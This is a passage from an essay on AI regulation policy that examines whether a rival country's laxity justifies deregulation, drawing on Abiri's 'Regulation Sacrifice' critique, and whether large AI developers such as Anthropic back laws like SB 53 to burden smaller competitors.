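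### Whether a rival's laxity justifies one's own

Governments use a version of the competitor clause when they argue that safety rules are too risky while a rival country has none. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a country can keep the lead it gains by deregulating, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that being ahead makes the country safer.

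He counters the first with data showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If dropping a safety test gets an American model released three months sooner, and Chinese developers match each model six months after its release, perhaps by learning from it, then they also get there three months sooner. The American lead stays at six months, and both countries have less time to prepare. The United States gains three months of lead only if Chinese progress doesn't depend on when American models are released.

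Abiri's second point, that good regulation often helps innovation, relies heavily on evidence from environmental rules. That evidence is stronger for the claim that regulation has small costs than for the claim that it generally brings gains. His third point is that weaker oversight exposes a country to risks from its own companies' models as well as foreign ones, for example by making it easier for small groups to develop biological weapons.

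But rapid catch-up also weakens the case for acting alone. If Chinese developers can reproduce a dangerous ability within months, an American safeguard against misuse protects people only for those months unless China adopts a similar one. Lax rivals are therefore a good reason to expect less from a duty that binds only one country's developers, and to seek a wider one. Dropping the duty would not necessarily make anyone safer, especially from accidents and thefts at that country's own companies.

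### The suspicion that incumbents want to burden rivals

Sceptics suspect that large developers support regulation because it would hurt their smaller competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to serve their own interests. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that AI companies behave strategically as governments compete over rules, and sometimes attempt capture. Governments then face a trade-off. If their rules differ, companies can move to the more lenient place, which the paper calls arbitrage, but they also have to cope with fragmented requirements. Lancieri and colleagues expect pressure for common rules among groups of countries with similar interests, and expect national rivalry to push against it.

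A company can profit from a duty it must meet itself. In the two-firm sales model, a fixed cost high enough to drive one firm out left the other earning more than it would have without the law. An established developer with plenty of money could reasonably expect to be the one that stays.

The suspicion that AI companies support regulation to drive out start-ups with paperwork fits SB 53 poorly. The bill does not require small developers to write a framework, and Anthropic praised that exemption when it endorsed the bill. In its own policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller companies unnecessary work.

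Large developers can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. They may support a law that copies what they already do and then use it to argue against anything stricter, or they may ask for a mild federal law that overrides tougher state ones. The requests for pre-emption and the companies' role in setting standards under the White House accord both create opportunities for this. A weak common rule would require little change from large developers and would not reduce the pressure to race.

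A company can support a law out of self-interest and still be right about it. Even if Anthropic backed SB 53 partly because its rivals were less prepared, the law still required those rivals to publish plans. Legislators can guard against capture by asking what a proposed duty would force its supporters to change. Anthropic said SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did.
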